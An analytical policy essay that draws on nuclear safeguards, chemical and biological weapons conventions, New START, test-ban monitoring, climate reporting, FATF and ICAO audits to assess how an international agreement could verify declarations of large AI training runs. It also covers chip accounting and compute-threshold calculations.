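Strategic points lie inside plants that the state has declared, so they are useful for testing whether a declaration is correct but much less useful for testing whether it is complete. After the Gulf War of 1991, the world learned that Iraq had been running an advanced secret weapons programme despite having accepted safeguards. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, an American government analysis, gives this discovery as the reason for strengthening inspections. The IAEA began a reform programme in 1993 and adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, a quarter of a century after the standard text.

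A state that accepts the protocol must declare far more, including uranium mines and the government's approved plans for its nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years. The IAEA also gains *complementary access* to places outside the declared plants. According to the Congressional Research Service (2017), the IAEA can ask to visit any location it specifies, with at least 24 hours' notice, to resolve questions about whether a declaration is correct and complete.

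The IAEA then considers everything it knows about the country. If it finds no sign of diversion or of undeclared material or activities, it can draw the "broader conclusion" that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. By June 2026 it had done so for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others that had accepted the protocol, according to the EU diplomatic service's *EU Statement, Agenda Item 5c*. Some of these evaluations have presumably taken years, since proving that something does not exist is slow even with uranium. The IAEA promises only credible assurance, which it distinguishes from certainty.

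### From uranium to chips

Chips suit this kind of accounting in some respects. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed treaties, repeats an earlier description of computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Manufacturers can give every chip a serial number, so a count of chips has none of the measurement error that comes with powders and liquids. A country that began the year with 500,000 advanced chips, bought 200,000 and scrapped 20,000 should have 680,000. If inspectors found only 640,000, they would ask about the missing 40,000. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, those chips could complete a run above the example agreement's threshold in about ten weeks.

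The number of sites should also be manageable at first. The IAEA already covers more than a thousand, and the data centres that could finish such a run within a few months are probably far fewer. Inspectors would have more sites to cover if developers learned to spread training efficiently over many small data centres.

Inspectors would learn less from counting chips than from counting plutonium, because plutonium is itself the dangerous thing and a chip is machinery. Plutonium also cannot vanish, so any that leaves one account must turn up in another or remain unexplained. A calculation leaves nothing to weigh, so even a perfectly accurate chip inventory would not show what the chips had computed. Harack and colleagues think AI agreements that resemble past agreements on civilian nuclear energy would be about as verifiable as those were. They regard making credible claims about computations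 as the new and central problem.

Timing is a little easier to translate. The nearest equivalent of conversion time is how long a secret run would take:

| H100-class chips used | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30,000 | about 14 weeks |
| 100,000 | about 4 weeks |
| 300,000 | about 10 days |

These periods are close to the nuclear ones, so inspectors would have a similar amount of time. But the IAEA's reporting schedule would be too slow. A state that moves material on 1 March has until the end of April to report it, and by then the two larger clusters could have finished their runs. An AI agreement would need notice before the run, as the example agreement requires, or records that arrive during it.

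A compute threshold depends on the current state of algorithms, unlike the significant quantity for plutonium, which depends on physics and can stay at 8 kg for decades. Scholefield and colleagues report that one proposed treaty would have its members review the threshold at least once a year, and that other researchers recommend revising it as often as every couple of months. A body that needed a new consensus among its members for each revision would soon fall behind changes in algorithms.

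A more basic problem is that model weights can be copied. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Unlike moving plutonium, copying weights does not reduce the original stock, so the accounts would not show a loss. Accounting can therefore help verify how a state makes its models, but it is almost useless for tracking them afterwards. The other government must also detect a training run before it ends to have any chance of reacting before copies exist.

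Most of these chips belong to companies, which a treaty between governments does not bind directly. The United States has dealt with this problem before, for nuclear inspections. A statute reproduced by CounselStack requires the government to give a site's owner or operator written notice before the IAEA can use its right of complementary access there. A similar law for data centres would be simple to draft but could be harder to pass through Congress.

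### Chemical factories

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons, but a large private industry still makes many of the ingredients. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. The convention is therefore a closer parallel to AI than nuclear safeguards are in terms of ownership and dual use. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international body in The Hague, carries out the inspections.

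The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules by how dangerous they are and how much industry needs them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with hardly any peaceful use, and no state may hold more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 contains precursors with limited commercial uses. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Plants that make large amounts of unlisted organic chemicals also have to report, because they might be able to switch to making weapons.

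| Type of plant | Yearly amount that triggers a declaration | Notice of routine inspection | Longest normal stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | Usually 200 tonnes | 120 hours | 24 hours |

Each company reports to an authority in its own country, which passes the information to the OPCW. Reports on the past year are due within 90 days of its end. For Schedules 2 and 3, the state must also declare its plants' planned activities for the coming year at least 60 days before the year begins. If a company later adds an activity, the state must declare it at least five days before it starts. This is probably the best precedent for the advance declarations in the example agreement. Private firms in a competitive industry have been telling an international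 body about their production plans for more than 25 years, and they could still change those plans at short notice.

States have declared about 5,000 industrial sites, far too many for the OPCW to visit every year. For the two less sensitive types of plant, a country receives at most three inspections a year plus 5% of its number of declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 200 such sites would receive at most 13 inspections a year, so any one site would have at most about a 6.5% chance of being visited. That is enough to deter false record-keeping if the penalties are serious, but too low to detect a brief violation reliably.

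The convention also provides for *challenge inspections*, which were meant to test whether members' declarations are complete. Any member can demand one at any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the host has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The host may receive as little as 12 hours' notice of the team's arrival. The two sides then negotiate the exact perimeter, and the host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives to let it inside.

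Managed access lets the host protect sensitive information once inspectors enter. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed substances. It may also limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. If the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that what it withheld is unrelated to chemical weapons.

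No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Western governments blamed Russia for nerve-agent poisonings in 2018 and 2020, but even then they preferred milder procedures. One explanation is that the threat of inspection has been enough to deter violations. Another, which seems at least as likely, is that governments avoid challenges because making one may force them to reveal intelligence, invites a counter-accusation and makes them look foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI agreement that relied on formal accusations to find undeclared training runs might create an inspection power that nobody used. Complementary access avoids some of this problem because IAEA officials can ask for a visit as part of their ordinary work, without one government accusing another.

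Sample analysis is the hardest part of the Chemical Weapons Convention to apply to AI. Traces of a chemical can remain in a plant after production stops, and inspectors can test for them with an instrument that detects only listed substances, so the factory's recipes stay secret. AI researchers would like a similar test for training runs, but none exists naturally, so it would have to be built into hardware or software. The rules of managed access would also need to change, because they allow a site to log off its computers. That is a sensible precaution in a chemical factory, but it would prevent inspectors at a data centre from checking the equipment they came to see.

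The convention's treatment of new chemicals is more encouraging. Its members first changed the schedules in 2019, when they added a group of nerve agents that included the type used in the 2018 poisoning. Frontier AI would have passed through many generations in that time. But the ban covers any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, listed or not, so the slow updates affected only which plants had to report and receive routine visits. The drafters of an AI agreement could similarly write a broad, lasting duty and put the threshold in an annex that technical staff can update.

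### Counting missiles under New START

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Each country sent its own officers to inspect the other's bases, without an international agency.

Twice a year the two governments exchanged lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers, with the location and unique identifying code of each. Between exchanges they notified each other when, for example, a weapon moved to another base or left service. They had sent more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, nearly six a day. They also exchanged some telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. According to the European Leadership Network's *Life without the New START Treaty*, which calls the system "highly intrusive", each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, all at declared facilities. Ten could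 take place at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage and repair sites.

Inspectors visited missile bases to spot-check the list. They named the base only after landing in the country, and the host then had to stop moving missiles at that base. Officers there told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors chose one missile, and the hosts exposed its front end with the warheads covered, so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design.

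A small number of random inspections can expose widespread false declarations but is likely to miss an isolated one. If a tenth of the entries in a list were false, 18 random checks would find at least one false entry with a probability of 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. If only one entry in a hundred were false, the probability would be about 17%. Inspectors could use the same method for chips with serial numbers, picking racks at random and comparing them with the declared inventory. However, an AI agreement would need more than spot checks, because a single false declaration about a frontier run could matter a great deal.

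New START had no counterpart to a challenge inspection. Each side used its own satellites to look for undeclared missiles and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites. Relying on satellites was reasonable for silos and bomber bases, but satellites alone could not show what a data centre was doing.

The treaty covered a few dozen sites, all under government control, with weapons that stay in service for decades. None of this is true of AI. War on the Rocks adds that the strategic situation also differs, because some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are roughly equal and that each can destroy the other. A state that hopes for a lasting monopoly in AI has not accepted this. The treaty is still a precedent for AI because two hostile governments ran a system of lists, notifications and short visits for years without needing to agree about much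 else.

Late in 2020 President Trump offered a short extension of New START if Russia agreed to new verification measures and a freeze on warheads, and Russia refused. President Biden agreed to a five-year extension two weeks after taking office, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Inspections had already stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In early 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation and demanded that the United States stop supporting Ukraine. Russia ended its exchanges of data, notifications and telemetry, and the United States then did the same.

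The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never replied to a Russian offer to go on observing the central limits informally. President Trump called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What’s Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations towards new limits that month, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentioned reports that the two governments had agreed to keep talking. The Trump administration says that any future agreement must include China, according to Straight Arrow News' *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*

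A dispute over Ukraine thus ended an exchange of missile data, and a dispute over Taiwan or chip exports could end an exchange of AI data. After Russia stopped sending data, New START still limited warheads, and Russia said it would respect that limit. The example AI agreement sets no limits, so nothing would remain of it if the parties stopped declaring their training runs.

### Listening for nuclear tests

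The 1963 dispute was over whether to allow three or seven inspections a year. The inspections were meant to settle doubtful cases, because seismic instruments could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake. War on the Rocks notes that the two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise of five inspections might not have produced a treaty.

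The value of an inspection quota depends on how many doubtful cases there are. Suppose, for illustration, that instruments left 100 tremors a year unexplained. Neither seven inspections nor three would provide much reassurance. If better instruments reduced the doubtful cases to ten, seven inspections would cover most of them. Similarly, if an AI agreement allowed a fixed number of visits to suspicious data centres, better records of what the computers were doing would make a small quota more valuable, and could matter more than negotiating a few extra visits.

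The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and the United States, China and Russia are among those whose ratification is missing. A commission in Vienna has nevertheless built most of the planned network of 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations record ground movements, underwater sound or very low-frequency sound in the air, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six of the tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017.

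States declare very little under this system. The treaty asks them to report very large chemical explosions voluntarily, so that others do not mistake them for nuclear tests. The stations run continuously and send their data to Vienna, where analysts process it and share it with the signatories. The analysts leave each government to judge whether a country has carried out a test. Inspectors could visit a suspicious area of up to 1,000 square kilometres, but only once the treaty is in force and at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council have agreed. The host could still keep them out of small, sensitive areas.

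A sensor network of this kind would not work for AI, because a training run sends no distinctive signal through the earth or the atmosphere. But unlike an explosion, which is over before anyone detects it, a large run takes days or months, so a working monitor could give warning before the model was finished.

The idea of building the system first does carry over. Governments paid for the stations and learned to use them while the treaty was stalled, and the data proved useful for other purposes, such as tsunami warnings. Two governments that are not ready to declare training runs could similarly test inspection equipment together in a data centre that handles nothing secret. The division of labour in Vienna is also attractive, because rivals can more easily accept a technical staff that supplies evidence and leaves governments to judge it. The drawback is that governments can look at the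 same data and still refuse to agree on what happened.

### Does AI need "an IAEA"?

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They wanted an authority that could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Scholefield and colleagues recommend a treaty that would let a network of AI institutes pause a model's development if its risks were unacceptable.

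The IAEA cannot license reactors or shut them down; national regulators do that. It publishes safety standards, but its safeguards inspectors check declared nuclear material and look for undeclared material. The standard safeguards text forbids them to operate a plant or give orders to its staff. An AI agency that worked the same way would verify declared training runs and search for undeclared ones, but would have no say in whether a model was safe to release. That is close to what the example agreement requires. The IAEA is not a precedent for an international body that could stop dangerous models, which would be more like a national nuclear regulator with authority over foreign companies.

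The comparison's second weakness is that full safeguards apply to states that have renounced nuclear weapons. The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the United States and China, have instead made voluntary offers, under which the IAEA selects facilities from a list that the state provides. Britain accepts safeguards subject to exclusions for national security (UK Government, 2018). The American offer had a partly diplomatic purpose. *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* explains that the offer was critical in persuading countries such as Germany and Japan to join the treaty, because it showed that inspections would not put their industries at a commercial disadvantage.

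The two countries that lead in AI have therefore never accepted the IAEA obligations that most other countries accept. Under an AI agreement copied closely from the IAEA system, nearly every country would be subject to inspection except those whose models matter most. New START is a better guide to an agreement between rivals who both have the technology and intend to keep it, because it imposed identical duties on both sides. The IAEA's accounting methods and the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules for private companies would still be useful in such an agreement.

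| | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START | Test monitoring | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Nuclear material and changes in stock | Chemicals made or used, and some plans | Missiles, launchers and bombers | Almost nothing | Large training runs, in the example agreement |
| Who checks | IAEA | OPCW | The other party | Network run from Vienna; governments judge | Undecided |
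| How often | About two field activities per site in 2024 | Capped yearly sample of most plants | Up to 18 inspections a year by each side | Continuously | Would have to match runs lasting days to months |
| What the host may shield | Anything beyond strategic points; sensitive designs stay on site | Papers, equipment and unrelated chemistry | Warhead design | Small areas during an inspection | Weights, data and methods |
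| Test of completeness | Complementary access | Challenge inspection, unused in the first 25 years | Each side's own satellites | The sensors themselves | Unsolved |
| Physical signature | Strong: mass and radiation | Strong: traces of chemicals | Strong: large, countable objects | Strong for most explosions | Chips, power and heat, but not the purpose of a calculation |
| Sites | Over 1,300 | About 5,000 | A few dozen | 321 planned stations | Probably few now, perhaps many later |
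| Ownership | Public and private | Mostly private | Government | Not relevant | Mostly private |
| Dual use | High | Very high | Low | Low | Very high |
| Speed of change | Slow | Moderate | Slow | Slow | Very fast |
| Can it be copied? | No | The recipe can, but not the stock | No | No | Yes, the weights can, in full |

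## Agreements that rely on reports and peer review

Many international agreements rely on governments to report on themselves, and in some cases officials from other countries review the reports. These agreements work without inspectors who search for what a state has hidden. The results vary widely. Over 40% of the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had not filed their yearly report five months after the 2025 deadline, and few officials read the reports that do arrive. By contrast, a bad review by the Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, can lead a parliament to pass new laws within months.

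### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 and has 189 parties. According to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), the treaty has no international organisation to carry it out, only a support unit that governments agreed in 2022 to enlarge from three people to four.

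In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information every year to reduce suspicion. Six forms cover laboratories and biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, national laws, past weapons or defence programmes, and vaccine factories. Forms for each calendar year are due by the following 15 April. Most of the design dates from 1991. The parties last made small changes in 2011, a year before scientists published the CRISPR method of editing genes.

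United Nations' *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), a transcript of a meeting in Geneva, records a briefing by the head of the support unit, which supplies most of these figures:

| Reports under the convention | Number | Share of the 189 parties |
|---|---|---|
| Filed by the deadline in April 2025 | 67 | 35% |
| Filed by 12 September 2025 | 108 | 57% |
| Filed in every one of the last six years | 63 | 33% |
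| Open to the public, as of mid-August 2025 | About 36 | 19% |
| Never filed | 35 | 19% |

Filing has improved. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) counts 106 reports in 2023 and 113 in 2024. As recently as 2020, 62 parties had never filed. The support unit attributes much of the improvement to its training, which has reached officials from 145 parties since 2022. Many of the missing reports therefore probably reflect weak administration rather than secrecy. In many countries, the official who compiles the forms has no legal power to demand information from other ministries. The unit depends largely on voluntary donations to fund the training and warns that the gains could reverse without them.

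Few governments make much use of the reports. At a 2024 workshop, the support unit surveyed about 60 of the officials who handle them. Only 7% regularly looked at other countries' reports, while 59% rarely or never did. The unit publishes statistics on how many reports arrive but does not analyse their contents. *BWC confidence building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also notes doubts about whether the reports are complete and accurate.

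A state can also file its forms every year while breaking the treaty. Russia told the Geneva meeting that it had taken part every year since the exchange began in 1987. At that time, the Soviet Union was running an enormous secret biological weapons programme, which President Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. The head of the support unit said that the forms were not designed to assess compliance.

Governments tried to add verification to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The final draft of a binding protocol would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of those sites at random, and members could have requested an investigation of a suspected breach. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that it would do little to catch cheats, because the same equipment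 can make vaccines and weapons. They also argued that visits would put biodefence work and drug companies' trade secrets at risk. On this view, the protocol failed both of Coe and Vaynman's requirements, because it would have revealed too little about compliance and too much other information.

Other governments wanted to carry on, but the negotiators worked by consensus. Richard Guthrie, who reports on the convention's meetings in the series CBW Events, notes that the talks could have continued without that rule (CBW Events, 2025). The consensus rule still applies. A working group has discussed strengthening the convention since 2023, and Guthrie's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that in August 2026 delegates refused to confirm wording they had accepted in informal talks. The parties' annual meeting the previous December opened and closed on the same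 day after procedural objections from Russia, he reports in *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025).

### Climate reports

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own climate target and reports every two years on its emissions and progress. The parties have agreed on common reporting tables, so methane from rice fields goes in the same category in every country's report. Developing countries that lack the capacity can leave out some detail.

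*Second Biennial Transparency Reports*, from the UN climate body (UNFCCC), explains that after a country files its report, technical experts review it and the other parties then consider the country's progress. The experts can point out that a figure is missing or an estimate has weak support, but the rules forbid them to judge whether the country's target is ambitious enough.

The first reports were due on 31 December 2024, and Green Network Asia's *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency* says around 90 countries met the deadline. That is a little under half of the parties, although the poorest countries and small island states may report when they choose. Pingault and Martius (2025), in *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*, counted 105 reports eight weeks after the deadline. None of the 90 parties yet to report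 belonged to the group of mainly industrialised countries that had taken on stricter duties under earlier climate agreements. By mid-April, the reports represented about 75% of the world's emissions in 2020, according to UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025), though their data ran only to 2022.

A committee follows up when a country misses a deadline. UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026) reports that the committee opened 208 cases in 2025, over late climate plans as well as late reports. The committee sends letters, offers consultations and describes itself as non-punitive. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties without the right to choose their own timing (88%) had met all their mandatory reporting duties. This is a respectable result for an agreement without penalties, but it took 18 months. The committee's letters may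 have helped, though their effect is hard to separate from the pressure that builds before each year's climate conference.

Review has become the slowest step in the process. In June 2026, a record 37 countries presented their first reports to the other parties (UNFCCC, *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports*, 2026). The committee expected another 37 to present in November, which would leave 108 still to present. Second reports are due on 31 December 2026, so most countries will owe a second report before they have answered questions about the first.

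### Money laundering

The G7 countries set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to follow its 40 recommendations against money laundering and terrorist financing, although the FATF cannot fine anyone.

The FATF and its regional partners review each country every few years. These *mutual evaluations* are done by a team from other countries that includes bank supervisors, police officers and prosecutors. The team reads the country's laws and then spends about two weeks interviewing officials and banks. It gives one set of grades for whether the country has the required laws and powers, and another, on 11 points, for whether the system works in practice. Governments debate the draft, and the FATF publishes the report with its grades.

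A country with poor enough grades usually has about a year to improve. If it does too little, the FATF may add it to the *grey list*, a public list of countries under increased monitoring, with a plan for what it has to fix. The FATF imposes no penalty at this stage, but foreign banks tend to check payments to and from a listed country more closely, and some stop handling them.

Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduces capital flows into emerging and developing countries by an average of 7.6% of GDP, but other researchers have found smaller effects or none. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries adopted laws against terrorist financing faster than unlisted ones. South Africa passed two such laws in late 2022 in the hope of avoiding the list. The FATF listed it anyway in February 2023 and removed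 it in October 2025, after it completed a 22-item plan.

The threat works less well on powerful states. In 2016 the United States received the lowest possible grade for transparency about who owns companies, but the FATF has never put it on the grey list, and even if it did, few banks could do without dollars.

### Air safety

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, has run mandatory safety audits since 1999. Its auditors examine the national authority that supervises the airlines, rather than each airline, using several hundred standard questions. The questions cover, for instance, whether the authority has enough trained inspectors, how it licenses pilots, and whether it makes airlines fix the faults it finds. The auditors may also visit an airline to see whether the authority's oversight matches its records.

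ICAO publishes the share of its requirements that each state meets, and the world average has recently been a little under 70%. It also publicly flags states that have not fixed serious problems. After auditors found such problems in Thailand in early 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO flagged Thailand publicly in June, and the United States downgraded Thailand's safety rating that December. Thailand created a new regulator and made its airlines reapply for their licences. ICAO removed the flag in 2017, and the United States restored the rating in 2025.

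### Why governments take some reviews seriously

| | Biological weapons | Paris Agreement | FATF | ICAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed format | Six forms, little changed since 1991 | Common tables | 40 recommendations and 11 tests of results | Several hundred questions |
| Reviewer | None | Experts, then other parties | Officials from other countries | ICAO's auditors |
| Publication | About a third of reports | Reports and expert reviews | Full reports with grades | Scores and serious concerns |
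| Cost of silence or failure | None | Letters from a committee | A place on the grey list, and wary banks | Other states may restrict flights |
| Record | 57% filed by September 2025 | 88% of parties with a fixed deadline had met their duties by July 2026 | Listed countries passed laws faster | Thailand rebuilt its regulator |

A fixed format makes reports comparable, but the biological weapons forms show that it doesn't ensure anyone reads them. Assigning a reviewer ensures that at least one person does, and publication lets outsiders find errors that diplomats would rather not mention. The Paris system has a fixed format, reviewers and publication, and it received most of the reports due, though many were late. Under the FATF and ICAO systems, a poor result also costs the country money.

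The result can hurt the country because people outside it need the result to make decisions. A bank has to decide whether to accept a payment, and a government has to decide whether a foreign airliner may land. No official has to make a similar decision based on another country's list of vaccine factories. Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, but reports under an AI agreement would probably have more effect if chip suppliers or foreign customers had to consult them before doing business.

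### Reviewing how a state supervises its developers

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes *jurisdictional certification*. States would set up an International AI Organization to certify that a country's regulation of AI meets common standards. Like the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), it would assess states rather than companies.

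*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary by Trager, Kreps and Harack, explains how trade would give countries a reason to join. To earn a certificate, a country would have to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and it might also have to stop exporting specialised chips to them. A few major players could begin, and others would join to keep their trade. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the proposal suggests a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the figure in the example agreement.

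The ban on chip exports looks easier to enforce than the ban on imports. Only a few companies make advanced chips, whereas a customs officer has no obvious way to tell whether an uncertified AI model helped design a car.

Under the example agreement, reviewers might assess a country that hosts eight data centres large enough for a run above 10^26 FLOP and whose authority received five notices of such runs last year. They ask how the authority would learn of an unreported run. They then check the files on two of the five notices to see when each arrived, whether the data centre's operator confirmed it and what the authority did next. If the authority has two employees and has never questioned a notice, it deserves a poor grade, even if the law is good.

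The reviewers would see a regulator's files rather than model weights or training methods, so a review would expose fewer secrets than an inspection of a data centre. It would also leave each government to regulate its own private companies, over which it already has legal power.

Critics object that peer review measures paperwork. A government can quickly pass a model law and never enforce it. The Financial Action Task Force's own figures support this objection. In 2022 it reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and powers, up from 36% a decade earlier, but that many still struggled to get results.

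One reply is that the FATF recognizes this gap, so its reviewers grade results separately and ask for evidence such as convictions and confiscated money. Reviewers under an AI agreement could likewise ask how often the authority had found a false notice and what penalty followed. The paperwork has some value too. Guthrie points out that compiling a report forces a government to check whether it knows about all the relevant work in its territory, and makes ministries talk to each other when they otherwise would not.

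This answers only part of the objection. Nobody can reliably measure how much money criminals launder, so it is unclear how much crime the FATF has prevented. AI reviewers would face a similar difficulty because tests cannot yet show that a model is safe. Developers in a certified country could therefore still build a dangerous one.

A bigger problem is deliberate cheating. ICAO's audits work partly because no government wants its airliners to crash, so the auditors are mainly looking for neglect. But if a government has approved an undeclared training run, its regulator may be helping to hide it. The regulator's files could still be in perfect order, as the Soviet forms presumably appeared to be. The proposal also excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes, where a rival would most fear such a run.

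Certification seems better suited to third countries than to the United States and China. A country that rents data centres to foreign developers may simply have a weak regulator, and the threat of losing access to chips would give the country a strong reason to strengthen it. The United States is hard to threaten this way because it controls much of the chip supply. China already faces American limits on chips, so it has less to lose, and it might well see certification as another form of export control.

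### A Paris Agreement for AI?

Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, argued for a broader framework in *AI needs its own Paris Agreement*, a 2026 essay in Pearls and Irritations. She worries that AI is improving much faster than laws, schools and public administrations can adapt. She admires how the Paris Agreement combines voluntary commitments with regular updates, reliable measurement and pressure from other countries. Because rivals trust each other so little over AI, she would also borrow testing, limits and verification from nuclear agreements.

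Her framework would include common definitions of frontier models, mandatory reports of incidents and independent tests of dangerous systems. Technical bodies would update the rules, and political bodies would impose consequences on governments that ignored their commitments. She wants developing countries and middle powers to have a voice, so that nobody could call the framework an alliance against China.

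The Paris Agreement's most useful feature as a model for AI is that governments can revise its reporting rules without a new treaty. They could never have agreed on one another's targets, but they did agree on how to report. An AI agreement could start the same way, with a common table for large training runs that becomes more detailed over time. Some of the table's headings might come from the OECD's existing voluntary questionnaire for AI companies.

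The Paris Agreement, however, lacks much of what Palacio wants. Its committee imposes no consequences, and no outside body sets a country's limits. Her plan is closer to the nuclear agreements than its title implies, so even if governments accept Paris-style reporting, they may not accept her plan.

Measurement is also harder for AI than for emissions. Outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from the fuel it burns and compare the estimate with its report. They have no similar way to check a training run, at least until monitoring equipment is installed in data centres. A two-year reporting cycle would also be too slow. If the computation used to train frontier models keeps doubling every six months, it will grow sixteenfold between reports, and a model could be trained, released and replaced before anyone reviewed it.

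Broad membership matters for climate agreements because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. Frontier AI is concentrated in the United States and China, which makes an agreement easier to start, but a single withdrawal could wreck it. When the United States left the Paris Agreement in January 2026, the remaining 194 parties still accounted for most of the world's emissions. If either the United States or China left an AI agreement meant to reassure them both, the other would have little reason to keep declaring its training runs.

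## Choosing what must be declared

A common reporting form for AI would need an agreed list of questions, and each question would involve Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security.

| What a state might declare | What another government learns | What it exposes | Who collects it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and sites | The largest run the country could carry out, and how fast | Possible targets, and how well export controls are working | Owners and chipmakers |
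| Planned training runs | When a stronger model may arrive | Research schedules and engineering efficiency | The European Commission, for models meant for the EU market |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into computers | What the model could do for its own country's armed forces | Developers and AI institutes; some US states require public summaries |
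| Safety and security practices | Whether a company has rules for handling a dangerous result | How it protects its weights | Companies publish part; the EU's AI Office receives more |
| How far AI does the company's AI research | Whether progress may be about to speed up | The company's most valuable methods and the size of its lead | Almost nobody outside the companies |

The US government has asked companies for most of this information before. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required them to report planned training runs above 10^26 FLOP, along with their safety-test results and security measures. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical peak of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips, had to report each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. American officials therefore know how to write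 such questions, though sharing the answers with the Chinese government would be a much bigger step.

A list of chips and sites is the least sensitive thing for a company to declare, since it reveals nothing about how a model works. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret buildings, partly because developers may learn to train one model across many data centres.

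Test results are more awkward to declare. If a state reports that a new model can find serious flaws in banking software, its rival receives a useful warning but also learns what the state's intelligence agencies may now be able to do. Reporting only whether the model exceeded an agreed danger level would reveal less, but the two governments would first have to agree on the tests.

Companies already publish a good deal about their safety practices, but the amount of detail varies widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that three companies had committed to publishing their risk assessments on a continuing basis, while most only listed the kinds of risk they considered. Microsoft scored 90% for how clearly it explained its internal governance, while Google DeepMind, xAI, Cohere and Magic each scored 10%. Even a high score shows only that a company has described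 a procedure, so a foreign government still would not know whether the company follows it.

### Measuring a training run

The example agreement depends on being able to say how large a training run is. The calculation is simple:

> training computation = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × share of peak achieved × time

Chips never sustain their peak speed for a whole run, because they spend some of the time waiting for data or for each other. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of peak. Together they perform 4 × 10^19 FLOP per second and reach 10^26 FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 10,000 chips, the same run takes about 289 days.

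The larger cluster needs 39 days at 30% of peak and 23 days at 50%. The number format matters too, since an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A common form would have to state which operations count and how to estimate them, or two honest companies could report different totals for the same work.

Governments can use the formula in reverse to decide which sites to list. To find every site that could reach 10^26 FLOP within 90 days, they should ask about sites with more than about 32,000 such chips. Because newer chips are faster, governments would do better to express that limit as total computing power.

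A very precise declaration would be a mistake, because the formula would also reveal the company's efficiency. If a company declared exactly 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips in 22 days, anyone could calculate that it achieved about 53% of peak, and a competitor stuck at 40% would learn that a much more efficient set-up is possible. Declaring the total in a broad band, such as 1 to 3 × 10^26, would hide most of this, and the other government would still know that a large run was coming.

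### Why a fixed threshold ages

If better algorithms make training three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today will need a ninth of that, about 1.1 × 10^25, in two years. The 10,000 chips that took 289 days would then need 32 days, and their owner would not have to declare anything.

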